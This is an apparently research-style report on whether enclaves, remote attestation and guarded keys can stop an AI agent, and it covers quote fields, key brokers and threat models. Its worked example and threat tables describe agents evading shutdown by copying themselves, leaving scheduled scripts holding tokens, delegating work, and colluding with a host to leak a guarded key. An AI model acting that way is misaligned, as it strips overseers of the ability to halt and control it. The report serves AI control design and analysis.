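# Stopping AI agents with trusted hardware: what enclaves and remote attestation can and cannot guarantee

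## How enclaves work and what an attestation quote contains

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a set of processor features that isolates a program's memory and execution from the other software on the same machine. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA build such features into their chips, and cloud companies sell access to them as "confidential computing". An enclave is a single program or a whole virtual machine running under this protection. It can hold cryptographic keys that the rest of the machine cannot read. It can also use remote attestation to give a distant party signed evidence of which software the processor loaded into it.

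Companies first wanted TEEs so they could process private data on computers they did not own. TEEs might also help stop an AI agent, meaning a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or other programs. The agent's owner, a regulator or some other stopping authority may want to stop it when the people running the machine, or the agent itself, will not cooperate. If the agent can work only inside an enclave, and only with a key that someone outside hands over, withholding the key might be enough. Nobody designed the hardware for this. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys confidential computing for agents and lists nine security goals, from keeping prompts secret to detecting stale evidence, but does not include stopping an agent.

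### The ordinary server

When an ordinary server powers on, a small program in the processor's read-only memory starts the firmware. The firmware starts a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a cloud data centre, a hypervisor then divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which looks like a separate computer to the software inside it. The application starts last and has the fewest privileges. The hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

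Suppose an agent has a stop command in its code. Whoever controls the hypervisor can copy the agent's passwords and keys from memory, remove the stop command, or save the virtual machine to disk and restart it later. They can also alter the software that reports whether the agent has stopped. The host is the machine, its privileged software and the party that operates them, and security on an ordinary server depends on trusting the host.

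### What the processor adds

A TEE lets the hypervisor manage the machine but blocks it from reading or changing what is inside an enclave. Most current designs do this partly by encrypting memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for virtual machines. The processor gives each protected machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller, on the processor chip, encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts them on the way back. The data are unencrypted inside the processor core, which has to compute on them. The hypervisor still allocates memory but can read only ciphertext. It can also observe which addresses the enclave accesses and when, which some attacks exploit. Disks and network cards cannot read the private memory either, so software in the enclave encrypts outgoing data and places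 them in a shared buffer.

The hypervisor can still stop giving the enclave processor time. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this among the things its design does not prevent, since an operator can refuse to schedule a workload or can terminate it. A paying customer would see this as a weakness, but it helps someone who wants to stop an agent, provided the host is willing. Stopping the agent is harder when the host is unwilling, and then depends on the other features.

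The first of them is measured launch. As the processor loads an enclave, it computes a cryptographic hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The recorded hash is the enclave's measurement. A virtual machine starts in stages, so the hardware also provides registers that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

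where ‖ means "followed by". Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a malicious component that loads late cannot erase the entries before it, or its own entry if the previous stage made one. That last condition is easy to overlook. Each stage has to measure the next before handing over control, an arrangement that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call layered attestation. In their example the read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel. If the kernel then starts an agent without measuring it, the record is accurate and the agent is missing from it.

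A remote party has little reason to trust a measurement unless a trustworthy key signs it. The chip maker therefore puts a unique secret into each chip during manufacture and certifies keys derived from it. Without the chain of certificates, as Gloria Z puts it, "all we know is that some key signed the hash". Under Intel's guide to its TDX technology, server operators must register each platform at first boot, even if it has only one processor, and again after adding or replacing a processor. Intel's registration service recognises genuine processors and issues a certificate for the platform.

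Sealing lets an enclave save data that it can still read after a restart, when the temporary key that encrypted its memory is gone. On processors that support sealing, the enclave can request a key that the hardware derives from the chip's secret and the enclave's identity. Only the same program on the same chip can get that key again, so an altered program, or the same program on another chip, cannot decrypt the saved file. Intel's SGX also offers a looser variant in which the key depends on who signed the program, so that a new version can read the old version's data. Confidential virtual machines more often fetch their storage key from an outside service, which checks the virtual machine first.

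Sealing makes it harder to stop an agent reliably. An agent whose working key is in a sealed file can restart after a power cut without anyone's approval. The processor also cannot verify that a sealed file is the latest version, so a host can supply last month's copy and the enclave will decrypt it.

### Which kind of enclave

Intel SGX draws the boundary around part of a single process and leaves the operating system outside it. This keeps the trusted computing base small, which is the set of hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. But early process-level TEEs had tight memory limits, as Gloria Z notes, and developers had to write programs specially for them. SGX suits a small component such as a key store or licence checker.

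Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine, and existing software runs in it with little or no change. In TDX, a small Intel module manages the protected machines, running alongside the hypervisor in its own processor mode. Intel's guide covers fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors and lists launching, shutting down and attesting a protected machine as supported. Later versions of the guide may add other features, including moving a running machine between hosts. Arm CCA uses a similar design on newer Arm processors and calls the protected machines realms.

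A confidential virtual machine's trusted computing base includes an entire guest operating system, and the agent may be running inside it. TEE isolation keeps the host from interfering with the enclave but does not isolate programs inside the enclave from one another. If an agent can run shell commands in the same virtual machine as the code that is supposed to stop it, only ordinary operating-system permissions separate them.

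Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, involve a different trade-off. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to run an open-source agent called OpenClaw behind a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. They explicitly assume that the user trusts AWS's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and to protect the enclave's keys. That is reasonable if the user distrusts only the agent's developer, but it gives no protection against AWS itself, which both hosts the enclave and signs the evidence. Guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38 percent longer than without the enclave. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole runtime has to fit in the enclave's memory. The AI model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, and the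 agent called it over the internet.

A common compromise is to run the agent's control program in an enclave and the model outside it, which changes what the enclave can enforce. Stopping the enclave stops that copy of the control program and cuts off access to any credentials that exist only there, but the model keeps serving other users.

### Joining the processor to a GPU

A confidential virtual machine needs protected graphics processors (GPUs) to bring a large model inside the boundary, because the GPUs hold the model's weights and do most of the computation. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu and colleagues stress that this mode cannot work alone, because it extends a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA publishes few details of the mode's internals, so the researchers reconstructed them by instrumenting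 the open parts of the driver and comparing the results with patents.

An H100 GPU joins a confidential virtual machine in roughly the following steps. The GPU starts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The driver in the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU then use a handshake to agree on a master secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. The published list contains 44 keys. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host's usual access to the GPU's registers and to a protected region of its memory. Software in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares up to 64 measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. The two sides then encrypt or sign the data they exchange through a shared buffer, which the host can see but cannot usefully read.

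Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space from outside. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do. They also found that some of the data used to manage commands travels unencrypted, so a host could learn about certain requests and possibly reorder or drop them. Neither finding exposes the model's weights, but both show that the argument for these GPUs depends heavily on components that outsiders cannot inspect.

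Published accounts differ on whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes model weights as encrypted there too. Gu and colleagues say that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory for it to process them, and that the firewall and the chip's packaging protect them. Their account of the H100 is more detailed, and the difference matters mostly to an attacker with laboratory equipment.

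Until recently, GPU memory limited the size of the model that a confidential virtual machine could run. Gu and colleagues tested a machine with eight H100 GPUs that could attach only one of them to a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing vendor, ran eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs together under Intel TDX and encrypted the links between them. The eight GPUs have well over a terabyte of usable memory, about 183 gigabytes each. Asad and Grunseid served a model with 229 billion parameters and compared protected with unprotected runs on the same hardware. Protection reduced throughput by about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. The overhead for training was 10 to 13 percent.

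Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its performance because each instruction to start work on the GPU had to cross an encrypted command channel, and so took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A test program that sent about 181 such instructions per step took 2.41 times as long under protection. When it recorded the whole step once and submitted it as a unit, it took only 1.04 times as long. The paper assumes the system is secure and does not measure how long attestation or start-up takes. Its results cover only one server, so they do not include the protected links that a model spanning several servers needs.

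For a large model, the practical choice today is a confidential virtual machine with confidential GPUs. SGX or a Nitro Enclave can still protect a small component that the agent cannot run without.

### One quote, field by field

A quote is a measurement and related data, signed with a key that the hardware maker has certified. In Intel TDX, for example, whose format is public, software inside the virtual machine requests a report from the processor and supplies 64 bytes of data to include in it. The report carries a code that only the same machine can check. An SGX enclave on that machine, called the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed report is the quote. TDX attestation therefore also depends on SGX.

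The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, names the main measurements, and code from the blockchain project Oasis gives the sizes of several fields. The parts that matter most are these:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 48 bytes | Format version and type of signing key |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version numbers of the TDX firmware |
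| MRSEAM and MRSIGNERSEAM | 48 bytes each | Hash of Intel's TDX module, and a measurement of its signer |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 bytes | Settings, including debug flags |
| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | Extendable records of what loaded afterwards |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Whatever the software inside supplied |
| Signature | 64 bytes | The quoting enclave's signature over the header and the report |
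| Attestation public key | 64 bytes | The key that checks this signature |
| Certification data | Varies | Certificates linking that key to Intel |

A measurement is useful only if the checker can compare it with an expected value, which it must have computed from a known copy of the software. In a sample quote from Phala's *attestation fields*, a page of vendor documentation, for example, RTMR2 is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters beginning 7cc2dadd. MRTD usually covers little more than the virtual machine's own firmware. The kernel, its settings and the agent are measured in the RTMR registers, if they are measured at all. Intel raises the firmware version numbers when it fixes a security flaw, so a checker can require a minimum version. The checker should also examine the debug flags, because a host can inspect a virtual machine that runs in debug mode.

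The format has no separate field for a nonce or for the enclave's public key. Both go into the 64 bytes of REPORTDATA. A nonce is a random number that the distant party sends along with its request, so that nobody can answer with an old quote. The enclave generates a key pair, keeps the private half in its protected memory, and might supply

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

which comes to exactly 64 bytes. It sends the public key alongside the quote, and the distant party repeats the calculation. If the values agree, the quote is fresh and belongs to this public key, and the distant party can encrypt a secret that only the holder of the private key can open. Intel's documentation for its quoting library adds that the hardware protects the integrity of these bytes but not their secrecy. The processor also does not check what they mean. If the measured software has a flaw and lets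 its private key leak, the quote will look just as good.

The certificates complete the chain. The platform's certified key authenticates the quoting enclave and its signing key, an intermediate Intel certificate authenticates the platform's key, and Intel's root certificate, which the checker should already have, authenticates the intermediate certificate.

Jin and colleagues ran the equivalent checks on their Nitro Enclave, whose own data field held a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. Changing a line of the guardrail code produced the wrong measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed document broke the signature in all 100 trials, and altering the response produced a mismatched hash in all 100. These trials tested whether the checks detect changes when the TEE works as intended. The measurement did not cover the agent, which the enclave loaded afterwards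 as a secret input to protect the developer's privacy. A valid quote can therefore lack a measurement of the agent that somebody wants to stop.

Each GPU has its own attestation report and certificate chain, so a model running on eight GPUs needs more than one quote. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, handles this with a small boot program. According to Gloria Z, the program runs first, enforces a configuration file that the measurement covers, collects the GPUs' attestations, and adds the results to the report that the processor signs.

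### Who checks the quote

RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), the IETF's reference document on attestation, defines the now-standard names for the roles. The attester produces evidence, the verifier checks it against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to release a key. The hardware maker usually acts as endorser, vouching for the attester's ability to produce reliable evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect. When a confidential virtual machine uses several GPUs, it can act as lead attester, gathering the GPUs' evidence and passing it on with its own.

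In one of the RFC's use cases, a manufacturer ships an encrypted AI model to its customers' devices, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. NVIDIA's reference architecture similarly uses a key broker, a service that releases a model's key once the enclave's evidence satisfies the policy. The key broker is then the relying party, and whoever sets its policy helps decide whether the model can start.

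The RFC describes two routes for the evidence. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a result, and can store it and show it to any number of relying parties. The passport model puts less load on the verifier and keeps working for a while if the verifier is offline. But it also makes an agent harder to stop, because the agent can keep presenting a stored result after the verifier has reversed its decision, until the result expires or the relying parties learn of the reversal.

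## Deciding what must stop and who might prevent it

US lawmakers have proposed requiring "kill switches" for AI systems, and some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that such a switch could sit at many levels, from the power supply of a single chip to the network connections an agent uses. Each level has an owner who can operate the switch and who may not be the AI's developer. Whoever orders a shutdown has to work out where the harm comes from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls that method, and how to verify that it worked. An order to "terminate the agent" doesn't answer these questions, partly because "terminate" can refer to at least five different outcomes.

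### Five meanings of "terminated"

1. The process halts. The agent executes no further instructions on the machine where it was running.
2. The agent cannot restart on that machine.
3. Nobody can start the agent on any other machine.
4. The agent's credentials stop working. Services reject its keys, passwords and tokens, whoever presents them.
5. Every copy that is already running ends, and so does every task that the agent delegated.

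Each of these can hold while the next one fails. For example, an agent might maintain a company's software. Its control program runs in a confidential virtual machine at a cloud provider and calls an AI model over the internet. The agent has separate tokens for the company's code repository and cloud account. It has also asked a second agent, which a contractor runs, to test each new release.

The company asks the provider to shut down the virtual machine, and the process halts within seconds. But the provider's management software restarts any machine that disappears, so the agent is running again a minute later. The company turns off automatic restarts and deletes the agent's files from the server, so the agent can no longer restart there. But an engineer who has not heard about the shutdown order restores a nightly backup stored in another region. The company shuts that copy down too and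 withholds the key that decrypts the backups, so nobody can start the agent anywhere. But a week earlier, the agent had written a script that contains the repository token. The script runs every night on a build server without any AI model, and the repository still accepts the token.

The company then revokes both tokens, and the script fails at its next login. But the contractor's agent has its own login and continues the job it received, which includes publishing any release that passes the tests. Before the company locked the backups, the maintenance agent had also started a copy of itself on a rented server with a separate account, and that copy is still running.

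Delegated tasks are especially hard to trace and end. When one ordinary program calls another, it passes a token with specific permissions, and revoking the token withdraws those permissions. Forough and colleagues observe that when an agent delegates, the user's original authorisation may exist only as natural language in the context window, the text an AI model is working from. In that case, there may be no token to revoke.

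A stopping authority does not have to achieve the five results in order. It could revoke the agent's account credentials first and leave the process running, which would be enough if the agent can do harm only through those accounts. An agent that scans strangers' servers for weaknesses needs no account, so halting the process and its copies matters more. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly write that blocking an internet address or access to a model can stop a person misusing a commercial AI service, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

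Even an agent that has halted may not have stopped for good. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, when a protected virtual machine gives up the processor, Intel's module saves the processor's registers, clears them, and restores them when the host next runs the machine. An agent could therefore execute nothing for a week and then carry on from the next instruction.

Live migration is another example. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel, explains how a host can move a running virtual machine to another server. The host copies the encrypted machine while it runs, pauses it briefly, and resumes it at the destination. Only one instance may run at a time, so the original can no longer run. The software inside takes no part in the move and does not detect it. Someone watching only the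 first server would see the agent halt and never restart, although it was still running on the second.

The time to stop runs from the decision to stop an agent until the agent executes its last instruction. In the migration example, the measurement must continue until the agent halts on the second server.

### Protecting the workload and protecting everyone else

TEE makers set out to protect a workload from its host, whereas someone who wants to terminate an agent is trying to protect other people from the workload. Arm (2021) explains in its security model for CCA that older forms of isolation, such as a hypervisor, keep applications away from the host's private resources but leave the applications exposed to the host. CCA adds protection in the opposite direction by preventing software with higher privileges from accessing what belongs to a realm.

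AMD (2020) draws the same boundary in its white paper on SEV-SNP. It treats the hypervisor, device drivers, host firmware and all other virtual machines as untrusted, and assumes that they may be malicious and working together. It fully trusts the processor, its security firmware and the protected virtual machine. An agent running in that virtual machine is therefore on the trusted side, even if somebody wants to stop it. The hardware does not check the agent's goals, and Forough and colleagues note that a TEE will faithfully execute an agent whose goals are unsafe.

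A TEE can even make it harder for the host to detect a malicious workload. NVIDIA describes three parties in an AI data centre who cannot trust one another. Model owners fear that the infrastructure provider will steal their models, data owners fear that someone will read their data, and the infrastructure provider fears that a customer's workload is malicious. Encrypting memory addresses the first two fears, but it also prevents the provider from inspecting the workload. Someone could put an agent in an enclave specifically to make it harder for others to shut down.

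A TEE is useful for stopping an agent when it protects a separate program, the guard. The guard holds a key that the agent needs to do its work, and controls when the agent may use it. The stopping authority then has the same need as the customers for whom companies designed TEEs, who want their programs to run unaltered on somebody else's computer.

### What the makers leave out

In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's main association, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view data in use, change that data, or change the running code. None of these three properties guarantees that the code will run. The consortium lists attacks on availability as out of scope and says that current hardware-based TEEs do not address them.

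AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine, for example through a timer interrupt, and can terminate a protected virtual machine at any time without that virtual machine's cooperation. AMD does not guarantee the virtual machine any running time, since a malicious hypervisor can refuse to run it. Intel likewise states in its white paper that protecting a virtual machine against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective of Intel TDX", and repeats the exclusion in its security specification for the Linux kernel inside such a machine. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani compares TDX, SEV, CCA and IBM's PEF and marks denial of service against the protected machine as out of scope for all four.

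These documents mostly describe what a company intended to build, and AMD warns that its products may fall short of the stated goals. That is a good reason to doubt a claim that nobody can read a secret, but it matters much less here, because the host's power to halt an enclave comes from its ordinary job. As Swidowski and colleagues explain, the hypervisor supplies the resources a protected machine needs and can withhold them. A security patch would not change this unless someone else took over managing the server. A willing host can therefore always stop an enclave on its own machine by withholding resources, without attestation.

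The same power lets an unwilling host block an order to stop. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes a threat model in which the host can deny processor time, memory and network bandwidth to an enclave. The host also controls data travelling between the enclave and the machine's devices, and can supply a false time. A stop message from outside has to pass through equipment the host controls. If the stopping authority encrypts and signs the message, the host cannot read or forge it but can still discard it. The guard then receives nothing, just as it would if the network had failed or the authority had sent no order.

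Lee, Kim and Park, in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, distinguish two ways a stop signal can fail. It may never reach the agent (delivery), or the agent may read it and carry on (compliance). They tested compliance by placing stop messages in web pages that agents visited. Their benchmark contains 550 harmful prompts across eight scenarios, and the message always appears on the second page, so every agent that has not already refused the task receives it. The results depended strongly on the underlying model, and each of the four kinds of message also disturbed harmless agents. Because the benchmark guarantees delivery, its halt rates are an upper limit on how well the method would work in practice.

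A guard in an enclave can solve the compliance problem, because ordinary code carries out the stop order instead of the AI model, but it cannot solve the delivery problem, because the host can block the order. If the host is hostile, the safer design makes the agent stop by default and lets it continue only while new permission keeps arriving. Blocking messages then stops the agent. The drawback is that a network failure also stops the agent, even when everyone wants it to keep running.

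### Who might resist

Whether stopping an agent requires trusted hardware depends on who might resist. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, divides attackers into other customers on the same machine, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. Forough and colleagues instead list outsiders who feed the agent malicious content, other customers on the machine, a malicious operator, and a compromised agent. Both lists concern the protection of data and code, and neither separately lists an agent and its host working together. That combination matters more for stopping an agent than another customer does, because another customer might steal a secret but has no control over whether the agent runs.

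| Who resists | Does cutting power suffice? | Does a TEE add anything? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software, with a cooperative host | Yes, for the process on that machine | Little on that machine, but a guarded key can disable copies elsewhere | Copies with other credentials, delegated tasks, flaws in the guard |
| The host operator, with an agent that does not resist | Only if someone else can cut the power | Yes, because the host cannot easily read the key or alter the guard | Blocked messages, false time, restored old states, flaws in the TEE |
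| The agent and the host together | Only if someone else can cut the power, and only on that machine | Yes, if the agent cannot extract the key; very little otherwise | Attacks on the guard from inside and outside, copies elsewhere |
| An intruder with physical access | Yes, if the authority controls the supply and the intruder has not taken the key | Some protection, mostly against simpler attacks | Attacks on a running machine's memory, extraction of keys |
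| The hardware maker, or someone who can coerce it | Yes, for the process on that machine | No, because trust in the TEE depends on the maker | False quotes, hidden access, leaked signing keys |

Cutting power halts the agent's process, but keeping it from restarting requires control of the machine afterwards. It also doesn't revoke the agent's credentials or stop copies elsewhere, and it shuts down everything else on the server. With a cooperative host, the hypervisor can terminate a single virtual machine and leave the others running.

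TEEs are best suited by design to a host operator who resists alone, but the evidence on how well they withstand one is mixed. ANSSI credits TEEs with making attacks from the host more complex, but concludes that the technology "is not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust. Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw in TDX that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine, and four that could leak confidential memory from Intel's module. Intel fixed all five before the report came out, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The version the team reviewed had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, largely to support new features such as migration.

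The consortium says it aims only to stop attacks from being "economically or logically viable", and it acknowledges that governments and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. An operator who earns a lot from an agent, or who faces prosecution if it stops, might also spend more on an attack than a snooping administrator would.

When the agent and the host cooperate, they may not need to break the hardware. Under AMD's design, software in the protected virtual machine decides which pages of memory are private and which it shares with the host. If the agent holds the key, it can copy the key into a shared page, where the host can read it. It can do the same if it gains control of the operating system in a virtual machine where the guard keeps the key. The guard therefore has to keep the key from the agent as well as the host.

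The makers also disagree about how much physical access a TEE should withstand. The consortium counts monitoring the memory bus (the wires between the processor and its memory chips) as a basic attack within its scope. AMD protects against removing the memory chips and analysing them elsewhere, but excludes attacks on the bus while the virtual machine is running. Intel claims protection against several attacks on the memory connection, but not against someone who physically restores old memory contents. After researchers reported an attack that required access to the motherboard, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack lay outside its published threat model.

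These exclusions matter even without a break-in. ANSSI's example of a physical attacker is a malicious cloud provider. A company that owns the servers can open them at any time, so an authority that wants to stop an agent against that company's wishes has to plan for physical attacks too. A TEE gives the authority the most protection when the uncooperative party has administrative access to the machine but no physical access.

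The hardware maker's position is different because the stopping authority relies on it for evidence. ANSSI groups the maker with anyone who can obtain the private keys stored in the hardware and with attackers powerful enough to coerce suppliers. Someone with these keys might produce a convincing quote for an enclave that does not exist. Attestation cannot reveal the forgery because its certificates lead back to the same maker.

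### The argument in five premises

The case for stopping an agent with a TEE can be written as an argument:

1. The agent needs a particular key for as long as it does the work that must stop.
2. Only the enclave holds that key.
3. Neither the agent nor the host can bypass or change the code that guards the key.
4. Permission to use the key expires unless the stopping authority renews it, or the enclave erases the key when the authority orders it to.
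5. No usable copy of the key exists elsewhere, and no copy of the agent can do the work without it.

Therefore, once the permission has expired or the enclave has erased the key, the agent can no longer do that work.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. It is narrower than "the agent has terminated", because a process without its key may keep running. It could still use the processor, read files it had already opened, or contact services that need no key. If the authority also wants the process to halt, either the guard must be able to end it or the host must cooperate.

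Premise 1 connects the key to what the agent can do, and the words "for as long as" matter because an agent may need a key only at start-up. If a key broker withholds a model's decryption key tomorrow, the model cannot start again here or on other machines, but a copy that the enclave decrypted today and still has in memory keeps working. If a key signs every request to a payment service, the agent needs it for each new payment, so withholding it can cut off access while the agent is running.

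The stopping authority's power to stop the agent depends on premise 2. If the agent's owner, the host or a backup service also has the key, the work will continue even if the authority withholds permission. The TEE's memory protection is meant to keep the key secret, while attestation is meant to show the authority that it is giving the key to the right enclave. Side channels, physical attacks and a dishonest hardware maker all threaten this premise.

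The hardware only partly supports premise 3, which concerns the guard's code. Measurement can show that a known version of the guard started, and isolation can keep the host from changing it afterwards. But NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things confidential computing does not prevent. If the approved version of the guard has a bug that lets the agent skip the permission check, its measurement will still match. ANSSI adds that cloud providers often supply some of the software inside a confidential virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it. The guard may therefore depend on code that the host wrote.

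Premise 4 offers two ways to carry out the authority's decision, and they have different weaknesses. An order to erase the key can take effect quickly, but a hostile host can block it by dropping the message, so an authority that expects the host to resist cannot rely on the order alone. Expiry does not depend on a message arriving, but it requires a reliable way to measure time inside the enclave, and the agent can keep working until its current permission runs out.

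Premise 5 extends the conclusion from one enclave to the rest of the world, and the hardware offers less evidence for it than for any other premise. A quote describes one enclave on one machine, so even a thousand valid quotes cannot rule out a copy on a computer that never sent one. The premise also leaves out part of the fifth meaning of "terminated". In the earlier example, the contractor's agent can still finish its task and publish the release with its own login after the company has revoked both of the maintenance agent's tokens.

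## Making the agent depend on a key it cannot copy

An agent relies on its model's weights, its saved memory, its credentials for outside services, and the key it uses to sign its work, and someone could lock any of these. Withholding the key has a different effect in each case, mainly because the agent needs some keys only once and others for every action.

| What the key unlocks | When the agent needs it | What stops without it | What can continue |
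|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | When the model loads | New starts of that model, on any machine | A copy already loaded, or another model |
| Saved memory | When the agent reads or writes stored records | Work that depends on earlier sessions | The same agent, starting afresh |
| Credentials for outside services | At login, or for every request | New access through those accounts | Open sessions, and access through other accounts |
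| Signing key | For every signature | New commits, payments or documents that need a signature | Work that needs no signature, and use of existing signatures |

### What to lock

Locking the weights has the widest reach, because it prevents the model from starting anywhere in the world. But it works only if nobody has an unencrypted copy, so it is useless for a model whose weights are already public. The agent must also be unable to read the weights after the enclave decrypts them, since an agent that copied them would no longer need the key. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Omega loads the model into a separate service. The agents send prompts to this service and receive text back, but cannot read its memory.

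An agent's saved memory can include conversation histories, retrieved documents and records of past decisions. Omega encrypts each record before writing it to disk and adds a counter so that the host cannot pass off old records as current ones. Without the key, the agent has to start afresh. The maintenance agent from the earlier example would lose its record of which releases it had prepared, but it could still edit code if someone gave it new instructions, and it could read any unencrypted notes it had left in the code repository. Locking the memory can therefore disrupt a long project but does little to stop a task that the agent can restart from a short prompt.

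An agent often does damage through somebody else's service, using credentials that are easy to leak. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe three common ways to store an agent's keys: in plain files, in a software vault, and in an isolated container that receives them only when it runs. In all three, the raw key is in ordinary memory at some point, where a sufficiently privileged program can read it. They report that OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Jin and colleagues ran in an enclave, leaked private keys less than five minutes after receiving a malicious email.

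Moving a password or access token into an enclave does not by itself stop the agent from copying it, because the service has to receive it and the program that writes the request can therefore see it. To keep it hidden, the agent has to send its request to the guard without the token. The guard then checks that the agent still has permission, adds the token, and makes the encrypted connection to the service. *Securing the Agentic Future*, from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association, proposes replacing fixed access keys with short-lived identities that an agent can get only after attestation. A stolen credential would then soon expire, but outside services would have to accept these identities.

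A signing key never has to leave the guard, because only the signatures are used outside it. The agent submits a document and gets a signature back. As long as a code repository rejects unsigned changes, the agent needs the guard to sign every change it makes, so withholding the key blocks the next one. This comes closest to meeting the first premise of the argument for stopping an agent with a TEE, that the agent needs the key for as long as it does the work.

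### When the model runs somewhere else

When the enclave holds only the agent's control program and the model runs at another company, the enclave has no model weights to lock. The closest substitute for a key to the weights is the credential for the model service.

The guard can add this credential to each model request as just described. Once the guard stops adding it, the control program gets no more decisions from the model and cannot choose a next step. Withholding the credential can therefore interrupt a task halfway through, which in one respect makes the agent easier to stop than one with its own model.

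However, the control program keeps running, and so do any scripts it has scheduled. It could also switch to another model. Someone with a different account at the same service, or with an open-weight model on a rented server, could restore the agent's ability to plan. The guard can prevent a switch only if all of the agent's network traffic passes through it. Omega meets this condition by giving agents no direct network access. Even then, the guard controls only the agents behind it, and a copy of the control program elsewhere can use any model it can reach. A willing model provider can close the account without trusted hardware, but the agent could still use other providers.

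### How a key reaches the enclave

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs packaged programs, called containers, inside confidential virtual machines. Its key broker is part of a set of services called Trustee. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* describes how the broker releases keys for encrypted containers, and NVIDIA's reference architecture uses the same method for model weights. For weights, the procedure is as follows:

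1. The model's owner encrypts the weights W with a key K and puts the result, C = Enc(K, W), on a disk or download server. The owner stores K in a key management service behind the broker and tells the verifier which measurements to expect.
2. The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures its initial software. A small program inside, called the attestation agent (ordinary code without an AI model), asks the broker for K.
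3. The broker replies with a challenge that contains a nonce.
4. The attestation agent creates a fresh key pair, with public key pk and private key sk. It obtains a quote that covers both the nonce and pk, and sends the quote and pk to the broker.
5. The broker forwards the quote to the verifier, which checks it. The broker then applies its own policy to the result.
6. If the policy allows the release, the broker fetches K and returns R = Wrap(pk, K), which is K encrypted so that only sk can open it.
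7. The attestation agent recovers K = Unwrap(sk, R), and the software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, W = Dec(K, C), in protected memory. The model can now start.

C and R pass through the host's disks and network, but the host has neither sk nor K. It also cannot substitute its own public key, because the quote covers pk. In Ortiz's slides on the Trustee protocol, the guest sends this temporary public key along with the evidence, and the broker encrypts its answer with that key.

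A stopping authority acts at step 5, by changing the policy, or at step 6, by removing K from the key management service. It therefore needs control of the broker, or at least an agreement with whoever controls it. Trustee's default helps a little, because it denies requests from clients that have not presented valid TEE evidence, according to *Attestation*, NVIDIA's guide to setting up the service.

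On AWS, the Key Management Service (KMS) is both the broker and the verifier. Instructions from Anjuna, which sells enclave software, list similar steps for a Nitro Enclave. The enclave generates a key pair, puts the public key in its attestation document, and attaches the document to a decryption request. KMS normally responds with plaintext, but according to AWS, if the request includes a valid attestation document, KMS encrypts the response with the public key in that document.

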